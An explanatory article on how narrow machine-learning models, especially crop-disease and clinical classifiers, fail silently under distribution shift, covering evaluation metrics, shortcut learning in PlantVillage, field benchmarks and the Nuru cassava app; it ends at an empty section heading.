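# Silent failure when narrow models are used outside their training domain

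## What a training domain is and what makes a failure silent

A narrow model is a machine-learning model that does one task on one kind of input, such as naming the disease on a leaf from a photograph or estimating the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Developers build it from examples with known correct answers, called labels. Its training domain is the range of inputs, people, places and conditions that those examples represent. Repurposing means using the finished model beyond that range, for example on another crop or in another hospital. This sometimes works well, but accuracy can also collapse. The failure is silent when the wrong output looks normal and no error message, drop in confidence or prompt feedback reveals it.

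A task's name usually covers more than the model's training domain. For example, developers might train a tomato leaf classifier on leaves they picked over one summer, laid on grey paper in a laboratory and photographed with one camera. A plant pathologist labelled each photo as healthy or as showing one of nine diseases. Users would know the product as a tomato disease detector, but its training domain is a few tomato varieties on grey paper under that laboratory's lamps. The developers didn't record most of these conditions because they hadn't deliberately chosen them. If a farmer uses a phone to photograph a living plant at dusk, the detector is being used for its named task, but the photo is outside its training domain.

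### Seven ways to score a classifier

A classifier makes different kinds of error, and the common scores weight them differently. Suppose the tomato classifier only distinguishes healthy leaves from those with early blight, a fungal disease. It classifies 1,000 leaves from an ordinary season, 50 of which have blight. It flags 45 of the 50 blighted leaves and 95 of the 950 healthy ones.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. A program that prints "healthy" every time would reach 95%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased leaves that the classifier flags (45 of 50, or 90%), and specificity is the share of healthy leaves that it passes (855 of 950, also 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged leaves that have blight (45 of 140, or 32%), so a farmer who sprays at every flag wastes about two sprays in three.

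Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, with every class weighted equally, however rare. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its positive predictive value and sensitivity, which equals twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses. Blight scores 90/190, or 47 out of 100, and "healthy" scores 94, so macro-F1 is 71. The program that always prints "healthy" gets 49, so macro-F1 ranks the two correctly. The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 can be wide in practice. *CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) describes a plant-health model with 120 labels, the largest of which had about 152 times as many images as the smallest. A simple preliminary classifier on the same images reached 85.39% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 68.70.

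Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, point out that two different formulas are called macro-F1 and that their scores can differ by as much as 50 points on the same results. The formula above averages the F1 scores of the classes. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, advise against using F1 at all in medicine, partly because it ignores the healthy people whom a model correctly classifies as healthy.

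The last two scores use the model's numerical confidence instead of its final answer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two blighted leaves score 0.9 and 0.6 and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the blighted leaf scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Chance would give 0.5. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A classifier that gives 100 answers at 80% confidence is well calibrated if 80 are correct and overconfident if only 55 are.

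A model can do well on one of these two and badly on the other, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every probability by 100, for example, would not change it. Van Calster and colleagues examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women whose data were not used to build it. AUROC was 0.91, yet 23% more women had cancer than the model's probabilities implied.

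### Four changes to the tomato classifier's world

Let $X$ be the photograph and $Y$ its correct label. The training data come from a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$. Distribution shift, as *Shift Happens* (2021) also defines it, is any difference between that distribution and the distribution of the data the model is used on. The joint distribution can be factored as $P(X)\,P(Y|X)$ or $P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$, and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

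The simplest case is a new camera. Its photographs are yellower and less sharp, so $P(X)$ changes, but a picture of a blighted leaf should still be labeled as blighted, so $P(Y|X)$ stays the same. This is called covariate shift. It wouldn't affect an ideal classifier, but a real one can do worse because training corrected its errors only on the kind of picture in its training data, and it has to extrapolate to other kinds.

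*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook, describes a remedy, which is to retrain the model with each old example weighted by the ratio $p_{new}(x)/p_{old}(x)$, so that pictures typical of the new camera count for more. The method needs overlap between the old and new data, because the ratio is infinite where $p_{old}(x)$ is zero. If the phone produces pictures that the laboratory never could have, reweighting the laboratory's pictures will not help.

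In an epidemic year, half of the leaves have blight instead of one in twenty, but the appearance of blighted and healthy leaves does not change. This is label shift, in which $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X|Y)$ does not. Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same, and accuracy and predictive values can be calculated from them and the new prevalence.

| | Ordinary season (50 of 1,000 leaves diseased) | Epidemic (500 of 1,000 diseased) |
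|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 90% |
| Macro-F1 | 71 | 90 |
| "Healthy" answers that are wrong | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

Accuracy stays the same and macro-F1 rises by 19 points, yet a "healthy" answer is now wrong one time in ten. Someone who looked only at those two scores would conclude that the classifier had improved. The rise in macro-F1 illustrates the caveat in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) that the score does not strictly treat all classes equally, since it still depends on how common each one is. The epidemic does change the totals, because the classifier now flags 500 leaves instead of 140, but a new camera that sets off false alarms could cause the same increase.

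Now suppose that a new pesticide scorches leaves, and that the scorch marks look exactly like early blight in a photograph. The same picture now has a different correct answer, so $P(Y|X)$ has changed. This is concept shift, and the photographs alone may not reveal it. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example with a classifier of cats and dogs. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight while the same photographs kept arriving in the same proportions, nobody could detect the change from the photographs. To tell scorch from blight, the farmer would need the spraying record or a laboratory test of the leaf.

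Finally, the farmer photographs an aubergine leaf. Aubergine is not among the ten labels, so every possible answer is wrong. Researchers who work on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs from a different distribution than the training data, call this semantic shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also calls it label shift, though most authors keep that term for a change in how often each label occurs, as in the epidemic. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and new conditions as independent kinds of shift. For example, a driving system may encounter its first bicycle, or it may encounter familiar traffic at night. Repurposing a model tends to involve both kinds at once. The aubergine leaf is a new category, and it is also photographed with a phone, in a field, in a region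 with its own diseases.

### Why the aubergine leaf gets a tomato disease

The classifier always names a tomato disease or a healthy tomato because it can only choose from its ten labels. It turns a picture into ten numbers, one per label, and picks the label with the largest number. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives the prediction as $\hat{y} = \arg\max_c f_c(x)$, where $c$ runs over the fixed list of classes. The function is defined for every grid of pixels of the right size, so even a photograph of a shoe gets one of the ten labels, none of which means "not a tomato". A further step rescales the numbers into percentages, but these add up to 100 across the ten tomato labels, so the largest percentage can be large even when no label fits.

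Engineers call this a closed-set classifier. A longer list covers more cases but doesn't remove the problem. Ahmed and Abbas cover 35 named crops or plant groups, and a thirty-sixth would still get one of their 120 labels. Identifying the crop first doesn't help either. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026) describes a two-stage design that predicts the crop and then sends the image to a part of the model that knows only that crop's diseases. This design would force an unlisted crop into a listed crop category, and then into one of that category's diseases.

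Skin-cancer software has the same problem. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, reports on a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average sensitivity across the classes) fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on images closer to the variety seen in clinics. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially difficult, but they don't account for the whole fall, since the cameras and the mix of patients can also differ.

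Developers can let a model abstain by using selective classification. The model also computes a confidence score $s(x)$ and returns an answer only if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$; otherwise, a person takes over. This works for the aubergine leaf only if its score falls below $\tau$, which the method does not guarantee.

### What a random held-out test measures

Before release, the tomato developers would normally hold out a random fifth of their pictures, train on the rest and report accuracy on the held-out fifth. This fairly estimates how well the classifier will do on more leaves from the same laboratory. However, the score is an average over $P_{old}(X,Y)$, while accuracy on the farm is an average over $P_{new}(X,Y)$. A held-out score of 99% is therefore compatible with almost any accuracy on the farm, unless someone has a separate reason to think the two distributions are alike.

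The textbook chapter describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students for comparison. When the startup asked for help, it was told that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, using age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. Testing on a random held-out fifth of the samples would have confirmed the near-perfect score, because the healthy samples in it would also have come from students.

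A random split can mislead even about performance within the training domain. Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, first got an R² of 0.991 from a random split of 414 rows of farm data. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a worse one.) They then found that a careless merge of two files had repeated each of 46 independent observations nine times, so the training set contained copies of test rows. When they held out whole years instead, the R² of one of their models fell from 0.994 to -0.20. Both the copies and the unfamiliar years contributed to that drop.

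Ahmed and Abbas found 3,233 duplicate relationships across the training, validation and test folders they had inherited, and rebuilt the split so that no known duplicates crossed it. Their reference model scored 98.51% on the rebuilt test set. They rightly decline to draw any conclusion from that score about unseen farms or cameras, because removing duplicates doesn't add data from new ones.

In medical statistics, "internal validation" means testing a model on data from the same source or population it was built from, and "external validation" means testing the finished model on data from a place or group not used to build it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling a randomly split test set "independent" because, although no patient appears in both parts, both come from one dataset. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues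 (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and described three forms of external validation. The weakest is a test on later patients, the usual next step is a test in another location, and the strongest is a test in another kind of care, such as general practice for a hospital model.

The line between internal and external validation is not quite fixed. *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in kidney disease, counts testing on later data from the same hospital dataset as internal validation. By its criteria, only 22 of 83 studies of learning-based models did any external validation. But an external test only shows how a model performs where it was tested, and success in one country is weak evidence that the model will work in another. Collins and colleagues want a separate validation for each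 intended population, and hold that nobody can prove a model valid everywhere.

They also describe a model that transferred well. It predicted deterioration in COVID-19 patients, and its developers had data from nine regions of the United Kingdom. The developers left out each region in turn, rebuilt the model on the other eight and tested it on the missing one. AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. Moving to a new region did not visibly harm the model's performance, but the developers could know this only because they had labelled data from every region.

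### Three conditions of silence

Ordinary software tends to fail visibly. *Robust AI*, another textbook chapter, contrasts a server that crashes or an application that throws an error with a medical system that keeps running but returns wrong classifications. The second kind of failure is silent when the output is well formed, the model's confidence does not fall, and correct answers arrive late or never.

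An output is well formed if the next person or program can use it as it stands. If a tomato-disease model labels an aubergine leaf "early blight, 94%", the result looks just like a correct answer. A crash leaves nothing to act on, so somebody investigates. A refusal ("this does not appear to be a tomato leaf") is also well formed, but it does no harm beyond delaying the user, who has to look elsewhere for an answer.

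The second condition matters because most systems use confidence to decide when to involve a person. Shin and Kim describe deployed vision models as accepting confident predictions automatically, so confident errors are accepted too. This safeguard also weakens when users need it most. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers that could abstain, using increasingly severe covariate shifts that included cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data. As the shift grew, the classifiers became worse at identifying the inputs they could classify correctly, and ended up confidently wrong.

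How long a failure stays silent also depends on how soon the correct answer arrives. A phone keyboard's wrong suggestion is fluent and may be confident, but the user sees the mistake within a second. The farmer who sprays against a blight that was never there may see the plant recover and credit the spray. In medicine the answer often does come, but late. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use in one large healthcare organisation. Confirmation took 24 to 72 hours for a model that predicted transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis model, and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic one. The models keep making predictions in the meantime. Teams without labels commonly track changes in the inputs instead, but as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, detecting a shift does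 not show how it has affected the model.

A team that knows the true outcomes can still miss a failure by checking the wrong metric. Over the first six months of use, the intensive-care model's AUROC barely moved, from 0.82 to 0.81. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when risk estimates are neither too extreme nor too moderate, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its risk estimates had become too extreme, and the ward used a fixed risk threshold to decide whose care to escalate.

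## Misleading visual cues in crop disease models

The tomato classifier in the previous section is invented, but many real ones resemble it, and a large share of them were trained on PlantVillage, a public collection of photographs. It contains 54,306 pictures of leaves from 14 crops, sorted under 38 labels such as "apple scab" or "healthy grape". In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) describes how the dataset's creators picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and photographed it with a single digital camera. Researchers call these laboratory images, although the photographers worked outdoors, in sun or under cloud. Models trained on PlantVillage usually classify more than 98% of held-out pictures correctly, but they misclassify most leaves photographed elsewhere.

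The usual explanation is shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, such as the brightness of the paper under a leaf.

### How training produces a shortcut

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that turn a picture into scores, so that the scores match the labels more closely. Any property of the pictures that improves the match gains influence over the scores. Training uses only pixels and labels, so it cannot distinguish a symptom from a side effect of how someone took the photograph.

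Differences in how crop photos were taken can indicate which plants are diseased. If a photographer takes pictures of blighted tomato plants on a cloudy day and healthy ones on a sunny day, the brightness of the grey paper behind the leaves predicts the label. A network can measure this brightness more easily than it can detect the faint rings of early blight.

A small calculation shows how far this can go. Let the classifier use two cues, and let half of the leaves have blight. The symptom cue indicates the right label on 90% of leaves. The brightness cue does so on 98%, because the photographer went back for a few forgotten leaves on the wrong day. If the two cues err independently, the best rule for this collection adds their log-odds, with a plus sign for a cue that indicates blight and a minus sign for one that indicates health:

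$$\ln\frac{P(\text{blight})}{P(\text{healthy})} = \pm\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}\;\pm\;\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} \approx \pm 2.2 \pm 3.9$$

The best possible classifier for the collection follows brightness whenever the brightness and symptom cues disagree, so the symptom cue never changes its answer. It scores about 98% on a random held-out fifth of the collection but 50% on a farm, where brightness has nothing to do with blight. The symptom cue would still be right on 90% of the leaves there. The classifier's confidence is 84% when the cues disagree and 99.8% when they agree, so it never drops low enough to alert anyone.

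More pictures taken on the same Monday and Tuesday would only reinforce the rule. A real network combines thousands of cues, usually including some symptoms, so outside its training domain it tends to do better than guessing but much worse than it did on its test set.

### Near-perfect scores and eight background pixels

The pattern was visible in the first well-known study of the PlantVillage collection, *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (2016). Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained networks in 60 configurations, and the best reached 99.35% accuracy on held-out pictures. PlantVillage often has several pictures of one leaf, so where they had records of this (for 41,112 pictures), they kept all pictures of a leaf on the same side of the split between training and test data.

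Mohanty and colleagues then gathered two small sets of pictures from outside their dataset, 121 in one and 119 in the other, using image searches and agricultural advice sites. Accuracy was 31.40% on one set and 31.69% on the other. Random guessing among 38 labels would give 2.6%, so the networks had learned something that transfers. A farmer also knows which crop is in the field, and when the answers were limited to the right crop, accuracy on the first set rose to 47.8%, where guessing would give 22.5%. These figures slightly overstate performance because they come from the best network on each set, which was not the same network both times.

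Mohanty and colleagues suspected from the start that their model might be using the background of the pictures. They removed the background, retrained, and got a mean F1 of 99.25 instead of 99.34. This small drop shows that a model can score well on their dataset from the leaves alone, but it doesn't show that the original model ignored the background.

Noyan's experiment showed that a model can predict many PlantVillage labels from the background alone. He reduced every picture to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the midpoints of the sides, where there is background and no leaf. A random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees), trained on only these pixels with default settings, named the crop and disease correctly on 49.0% of held-out pictures. The same procedure scored 11.7% on a collection of handwritten digits, close to the 10% expected from guessing,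 so the method doesn't produce high scores by itself.

Noyan compares the 49.0% with 2.6% for guessing, which slightly overstates the gap because the labels are not equally common. *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) counts 5,507 orange leaves in PlantVillage, all with the same disease. A program that always gave that answer would be right about 10% of the time, which is still far below 49%.

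The cue probably comes from what Noyan calls capture bias, in which leaves with the same label tend to share a photographer, a day and a kind of light. Light falls on the leaf as well as on the paper, so cutting away the paper removes only part of the cue. This would explain why Mohanty and colleagues' model performed almost as well after they removed the backgrounds. Noyan's direct test of the idea provides weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result. It predicts the label from a single number, the picture's blur, and is right for 11.7% of whole pictures and 10.0% of cut-out leaves, about what the program that always answers "orange" would get.

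The eight-pixel result shows that the background offered a strong shortcut to a network trained on whole pictures, and training reinforces whatever lowers the error. It doesn't prove that such a network uses the background.

The two papers disagree about the remedy. Mohanty and colleagues expected that more pictures, with more variety, would be enough to substantially raise accuracy on pictures from outside the dataset. Noyan objects that new pictures can bring new shortcuts, and cites a study that extended PlantVillage to 58 labels, of which 48% had only laboratory pictures and 31% had only field pictures. A network trained on that collection can rule out a large share of the labels just by recognizing whether a picture was taken in a laboratory or in a field.

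### Two benchmarks that separate laboratory and field

*Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026), the source of the two-stage design described earlier, tests the same weakness on a larger scale. It combines six public datasets from the United States, India, Ghana, Uganda and Tanzania into a benchmark named MLD, with 167,427 images, 18 crops and 56 labels. The six include PlantVillage and PlantDoc, a set of 2,569 pictures of 13 crops with cluttered backgrounds, uneven light and no standard framing of the leaf.

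The MLD researchers trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network (one that scans a picture with small filters), on PlantVillage. Its macro-F1 for identifying diseases was 98.91 on held-out PlantVillage pictures but 11.46 on PlantDoc. The two-stage version fell from 99.07 to 12.88. The ordinary version was also poor at identifying the crop, with a macro-F1 of 23.29 on PlantDoc.

Even when this network was trained on PlantDoc, it scored only 57.37 on held-out PlantDoc pictures. About 41 points of the 87-point fall therefore reflect PlantDoc being a harder collection, and the other 46 or so reflect training on PlantVillage instead of PlantDoc. The 46 points are the better estimate of the drop caused by the wrong training domain. That estimate is probably too low, because PlantDoc provided only about 2,000 training pictures, and a larger field collection might have raised the 57.37.

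The cause of the 46-point gap is also unclear. The MLD paper describes it as a cross-region gap, but PlantDoc differs from PlantVillage in camera, light and background as well as country, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of region. A model trained on PlantVillage might do just as badly on cluttered phone pictures from the same region.

As a remedy, they trained one model on all six datasets, and the two-stage version's score on PlantDoc rose from 12.88 to 39.64, which they credit to the diversity of the data. But the pooled training set included PlantDoc's training pictures, so this is not a test on an unfamiliar source. The same network trained on PlantDoc alone scored 58.09. The model trained with some 130,000 additional pictures from other sources thus scored 18 points lower on PlantDoc, perhaps partly because it had more labels to confuse. This result is at least as consistent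 with Noyan's warning as with the case for diversity.

Mooraj and colleagues built AgriPath to separate laboratory pictures from field pictures more cleanly. Each picture is labelled with its source. They trained seven models on a subset of 28,482 pictures, covering 65 combinations of crop and disease, and compared them under three training regimes. The table gives macro-F1 for two of these models, ResNet-50 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ResNet-50 is a larger relative of the MLD network, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a vision-language model (VLM), trained on images together with text, which they fine-tuned on the leaf pictures.

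| Training pictures | ResNet-50, laboratory test | ResNet-50, field test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, laboratory test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, field test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 96.7 | 4.3 | 94.1 | 24.6 |
| Field only | 13.4 | 73.2 | 20.7 | 73.8 |
| Both | 97.2 | 69.9 | 92.8 | 78.4 |

A score of 4.3 is close to the 1.9 that Mooraj and colleagues got from random answers on the full test set. They trained the laboratory-only ResNet-50 with nine combinations of settings, and its field score was low every time, between 3.5 and 4.8.

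Part of the fall in performance comes from missing training examples rather than shortcuts. Some field diseases were absent from the laboratory pictures, so a model trained only on those pictures scores zero on them. Phaeosphaeria leaf spot of corn is one, because all the laboratory corn pictures come from PlantVillage, which has no label for it. Some rice conditions were probably missing too, since one field collection covers ten and the only laboratory collection covers four.

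As a rough bound, suppose that half of the field labels had no laboratory pictures, that all labels were equally common, and that a model correctly classified every leaf with one of the other labels. It would misclassify the rest under those labels, and its macro-F1 would be about 33. Missing labels therefore can't explain ResNet-50's 4.3, but they might explain a good part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's shortfall. A field score for the shared labels alone would show how much the missing labels matter, but Mooraj and colleagues don't give one.

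The VLM's advantage also shrinks once field pictures are available for training. When trained on both laboratory and field pictures, the convolutional network averaged a field F1 of 82.0 and the generative VLM 82.4 on the 12 labels with a balanced mix of the two, though each label had at most 23 field pictures in the test. On eight labels with mostly laboratory pictures, the scores were 72.1 and 76.6. In this comparison, broad pretraining helped most where field pictures for training were scarce.

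Adding laboratory pictures to the training data did not improve ResNet-50's field scores. Over the nine settings, they ranged from 68.3 to 76.7 with field pictures only and from 63.8 to 70.0 with both kinds. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's field score rose from 73.8 to 78.4 with the added laboratory pictures. The field scores in the bottom row of the table come from pictures in the same collections as the field training data, so scores could still be lower on a farm with a different camera.

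One of the network's errors may come from a shortcut of the kind Noyan warned about. The ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of picture had most trouble with common rust of corn, which it often labelled phaeosphaeria leaf spot. In one example, a field picture of a rusty leaf, it gave leaf spot 66% and rust 28%. Mooraj and colleagues suggest that the network relied too much on the shape of the damage. It may instead have associated field backgrounds with leaf spot, because in this collection leaf spot appears only in field pictures, while rust appears in both kinds. The team's experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

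The errors also differ in how easily a user would notice them. Some of the generative models in AgriPath failed visibly, naming crops that don't exist, such as "icicle apple", or returning nothing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on laboratory pictures gave a valid crop and disease in 100% of its answers, so its errors on field pictures looked like ordinary diagnoses.

### Attention maps and masked backgrounds

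Test scores show that a model failed but not which visual cue caused the failure. Two other studies from 2026 looked for the cue, one by mapping which parts of an image influenced the model's answer and the other by erasing the background.

Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026), in *TinyCNN*, built a network with 193,190 weights, small enough to run on a cheap phone. It scored 98.88% on held-out PlantVillage pictures but only 13.10% on 252 PlantDoc pictures. Eleven of the 38 PlantVillage labels have no match in PlantDoc's test pictures, but barring the network from using them raised accuracy only to 17.06%. MobileNetV2, a larger network first trained on general photographs, scored 99.77% on PlantVillage and 28.57% on PlantDoc.

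To find out why, Ho-Lam and Nguyen used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to the predicted label. In every PlantDoc example they show, more than 80% of the heat was outside the leaf. This was true even of healthy leaves that the network labelled correctly, so it may have been right for the wrong reason. They take this as a sign of shortcut learning.

The heat maps are weak evidence for that. They cover only a few displayed examples, and Ho-Lam and Nguyen describe the measure as qualitative, partly because it depends on where one draws the leaf's outline. It also depends on how much of the frame the leaf fills. If a leaf fills a fifth of the picture, evenly spread heat would also be 80% outside it. And a heat map of an unfamiliar field picture doesn't show which cues the network used to score 98.88% within its training domain.

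Paul (2026) got a different result from the same method in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*. Paul used heat maps for 12 predictions, six right and six wrong, to measure how much heat fell near the edge of the picture. In 11 of the 12, the edge had less heat than it would have if the heat were spread evenly. The correct predictions had slightly more heat there than the wrong ones, the reverse of what reliance on the background would suggest. Twelve predictions are too few to settle much, and the edge of a picture isn't the same as the area outside a leaf. Even so, anyone who cites heat maps as proof of the background explanation needs to account for both studies.

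Paul's main experiment is more informative because it changes the pictures and measures the effect. It uses three collections of rice leaf pictures from Bangladesh, 5,419 pictures in total. One collection was taken in an indoor studio with white backgrounds, and the other two were taken in fields. Because all three come from one country, regional differences matter less than in the comparison with PlantDoc. Paul trained three convolutional networks on each collection and tested them on the other two, using only the labels that the training and test collections shared.

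Mean macro-F1 was 72 within a collection and 44 across collections. On average, the networks did no better across collections than guessing, which would also score about 44 if the labels were equally common, because four of the six transfers involve two labels and the other two involve three. Some transfers did better than this (one reached 60) and others did worse.

Paul then used automatic segmentation to black out everything except the leaf, and trained and tested the networks again. This raised accuracy by 6.6 points on average, but it should have restored most of the lost accuracy if the background had been the whole problem. The benefit was large and consistent in one direction between the two field collections, and variable or absent in other transfers. If masking did nothing, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (*p* = 0.062). The evidence is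 somewhat weaker than that, because the 36 comparisons reuse the same three collections and are not independent.

The background probably matters in some of these transfers, but it can't be the only factor. Noyan's point about light applies here too, since a masked leaf keeps the colour and sharpness of the original photograph. Segmentation also makes mistakes and may cut off diseased edges. The field collections were difficult even for networks trained and tested within them, which scored only 62 and 64.

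Paul tried other remedies, with mixed success. Stronger augmentation (randomly rotating and recolouring the training pictures) added 7.0 points and helped in 15 of 18 cases. But the paper lists the same transformations for the original runs, so it is hard to tell what changed. Another method, which recalculates a network's internal averages on the new pictures without using any labels, lowered ResNet-50's score in all six transfers. It tended to do more harm when the mix of diseases differed more between the two collections, which suggests that it corrected for a change in how common the diseases were as if it were a change in lighting.

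Paul also trained on two of the collections and tested on the third. MLD's pooled model was not tested this way, because its training data included every source. Training on the extra collection did not recover the lost performance. Three collections allow only a small test of whether diversity helps, but the result does not suggest that more data alone will fix the problem.

### From apple leaves to corn leaves

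The comparisons so far change the style of photograph and keep the crops mostly the same. *Plant Disease Detection through Multimodal Large Language Models and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Roumeliotis, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the crop and keeps the general style of photograph the same, using apple and corn leaves that both come from PlantVillage.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, to sort apple leaves into four classes: healthy, scab, black rot and rust. They then tested it on 160 corn leaves, also with four classes: healthy, grey leaf spot, northern leaf blight and rust. This test is possible with GPT-4o because its instructions list the permitted answers, whereas an ordinary apple classifier has fixed labels.

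The best accuracy on corn from a model fine-tuned on apples was 66.87%, down from 95.63% on apples. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning scored 68.75% on the same corn leaves, three more correct answers out of 160. The apple training had therefore contributed nothing measurable, and the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing among four classes is not evidence of partial transfer. A version fine-tuned on corn reached 91.87%, so the corn leaves were not especially hard to classify.

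With smaller images, at 150 pixels, fine-tuning on apples lowered accuracy on corn from 69.37% to 49.38%. At full size, fine-tuning on corn raised accuracy on apples from 56.87% to 62.50%, or nine more leaves classified correctly. Roumeliotis and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to generalise across species, and attribute this to differences in how leaves and diseases look.

The untuned score is needed to interpret the other two. Someone considering the apple model for corn might see 66.87%, conclude that the model had learned to recognize leaf disease in general, and expect a little more apple data to improve it.

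### PlantVillage Nuru, from one coast to many countries

PlantVillage Nuru is a free phone app that diagnoses crop diseases in the field without an internet connection. Pennsylvania State University developed it with the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA), the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and others. Its cassava model was trained on 2,756 pictures of cassava leaves of several varieties at field sites in coastal Tanzania, not on the PlantVillage leaf collection described above, which contains no cassava. The model is designed to identify two viral diseases, cassava mosaic and cassava brown streak, and damage by the cassava green mite.

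*Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) compares the app's diagnoses with those of the people it was meant to help. The team took 170 pictures of leaves from a farm in Mkuranga, south of Dar es Salaam, and had ten cassava experts agree on a diagnosis for each. The app's 2020 version got 65% right. Researchers trained in cassava diseases averaged 86%, and agricultural extension officers, who advise farmers, got 40–58%. Farmers got 18–31%, so the app was a clear improvement for those with no expert nearby.

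The app analyzed leaves displayed on a laptop screen, although a separate comparison found similar accuracy on screen and on living plants. The farm was in the same coastal part of Tanzania as the training sites, so the 65% describes the app's performance in conditions fairly close to those it was trained on.

Accuracy also depended on the phone. The 2018 version got 54% of the pictures right on a Huawei P10 and 30% on a Samsung Galaxy 4, with the same leaves on the same screen. Only the device had changed, so this is an unusually pure case of covariate shift. The 2020 version scored between 62% and 68% on all five phones in the test, so something the developers changed in between largely removed the problem.

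In a field test on 50 living plants, checking a single leaf was often not enough. The app recognised mosaic on 59% of the leaves from plants with that disease and mite damage on 56%, but brown streak on only 21%. Many of the brown streak errors occurred because infected plants often show weak symptoms or none on their upper leaves. A farmer who checks one leaf without symptoms may therefore keep an infected plant.

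Using six leaves per plant, three from the top and three from the bottom, raised accuracy to 74–88%. (The paper's detailed results give 93% for mosaic and for mites, and 73% for brown streak.) The developers built the six-leaf procedure into the app. This simple fix required no new model, only a test that compared how the app was used with how experts inspect the whole plant.

Checking more leaves per plant also creates more chances for a false alarm. The app was right on 90% of the healthy plants' leaves. If it flagged a plant whenever any one of six leaves looked diseased, and if its errors were independent, it would pass only $0.9^6$, or 53%, of healthy plants. Its actual rule for combining leaves may be better, but only five of the 50 plants in the field test were healthy, which is too few to tell.

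The experts whose judgement served as the correct answer were also sometimes wrong. Mrisho and colleagues found that two experts' visual diagnoses matched laboratory tests for the viruses on 95% of plants for mosaic and 81% for brown streak. Agreement with experts is therefore a better measure of the app's accuracy for mosaic than for brown streak.

The app has since spread well beyond its first training sites. UCLA's *Using the Nuru app to detect diseases on cassava* reports its use for monitoring cassava diseases in 19 African countries. By 2020 it could also detect damage by the fall armyworm, a pest of maize and other plants, and Mrisho and colleagues announced that extensions for early and late blight of potato and for a viral disease of maize would follow. The PlantwisePlus Blog (2020) reported a $250,000 grant from CGIAR, an international agricultural research partnership, to expand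 the project, with models planned for more crops and diseases.

The plans describe developing a model for potato, not using the cassava model on potato leaves. The tests by Mrisho and colleagues cover only cassava, so their results of 65% and 74–88% don't indicate accuracy on potato. The tests also aren't evidence that the potato model went untested.

*Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app) for diagnosis of cassava* (Wosula, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2024) reports a direct check of the app on the same crop in new places. The project gave phones and training to 30 extension officers in Tanzania and Zambia, and researchers and officers collected data on all three cassava problems. Both the app and the officers often misdiagnosed green mite damage. The report recommends further work on the model and regular training for its users.

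Its summary gives no rates and does not separate Zambia from Tanzania, so it can't show that crossing the border caused the errors. The later finding is surprising because green mite was one of the app's better results in 2020, at 93% with six leaves. How people used the app might partly explain it. Mite damage shows mainly on upper leaves, and in the 2020 field test two lower leaves gave the right diagnosis only 53% of the time. An officer who photographed the wrong leaves would get poor results even with an unchanged model and a familiar disease.

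The officers' own errors are the more worrying part of the finding. Some mistakes are tolerable in an app that assists a skilled person, because that person will notice many of them. But the officers, like the app, were unreliable at diagnosing green mites, so a wrong diagnosis could easily look right to them.

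## Risk scores applied to different patients and populations

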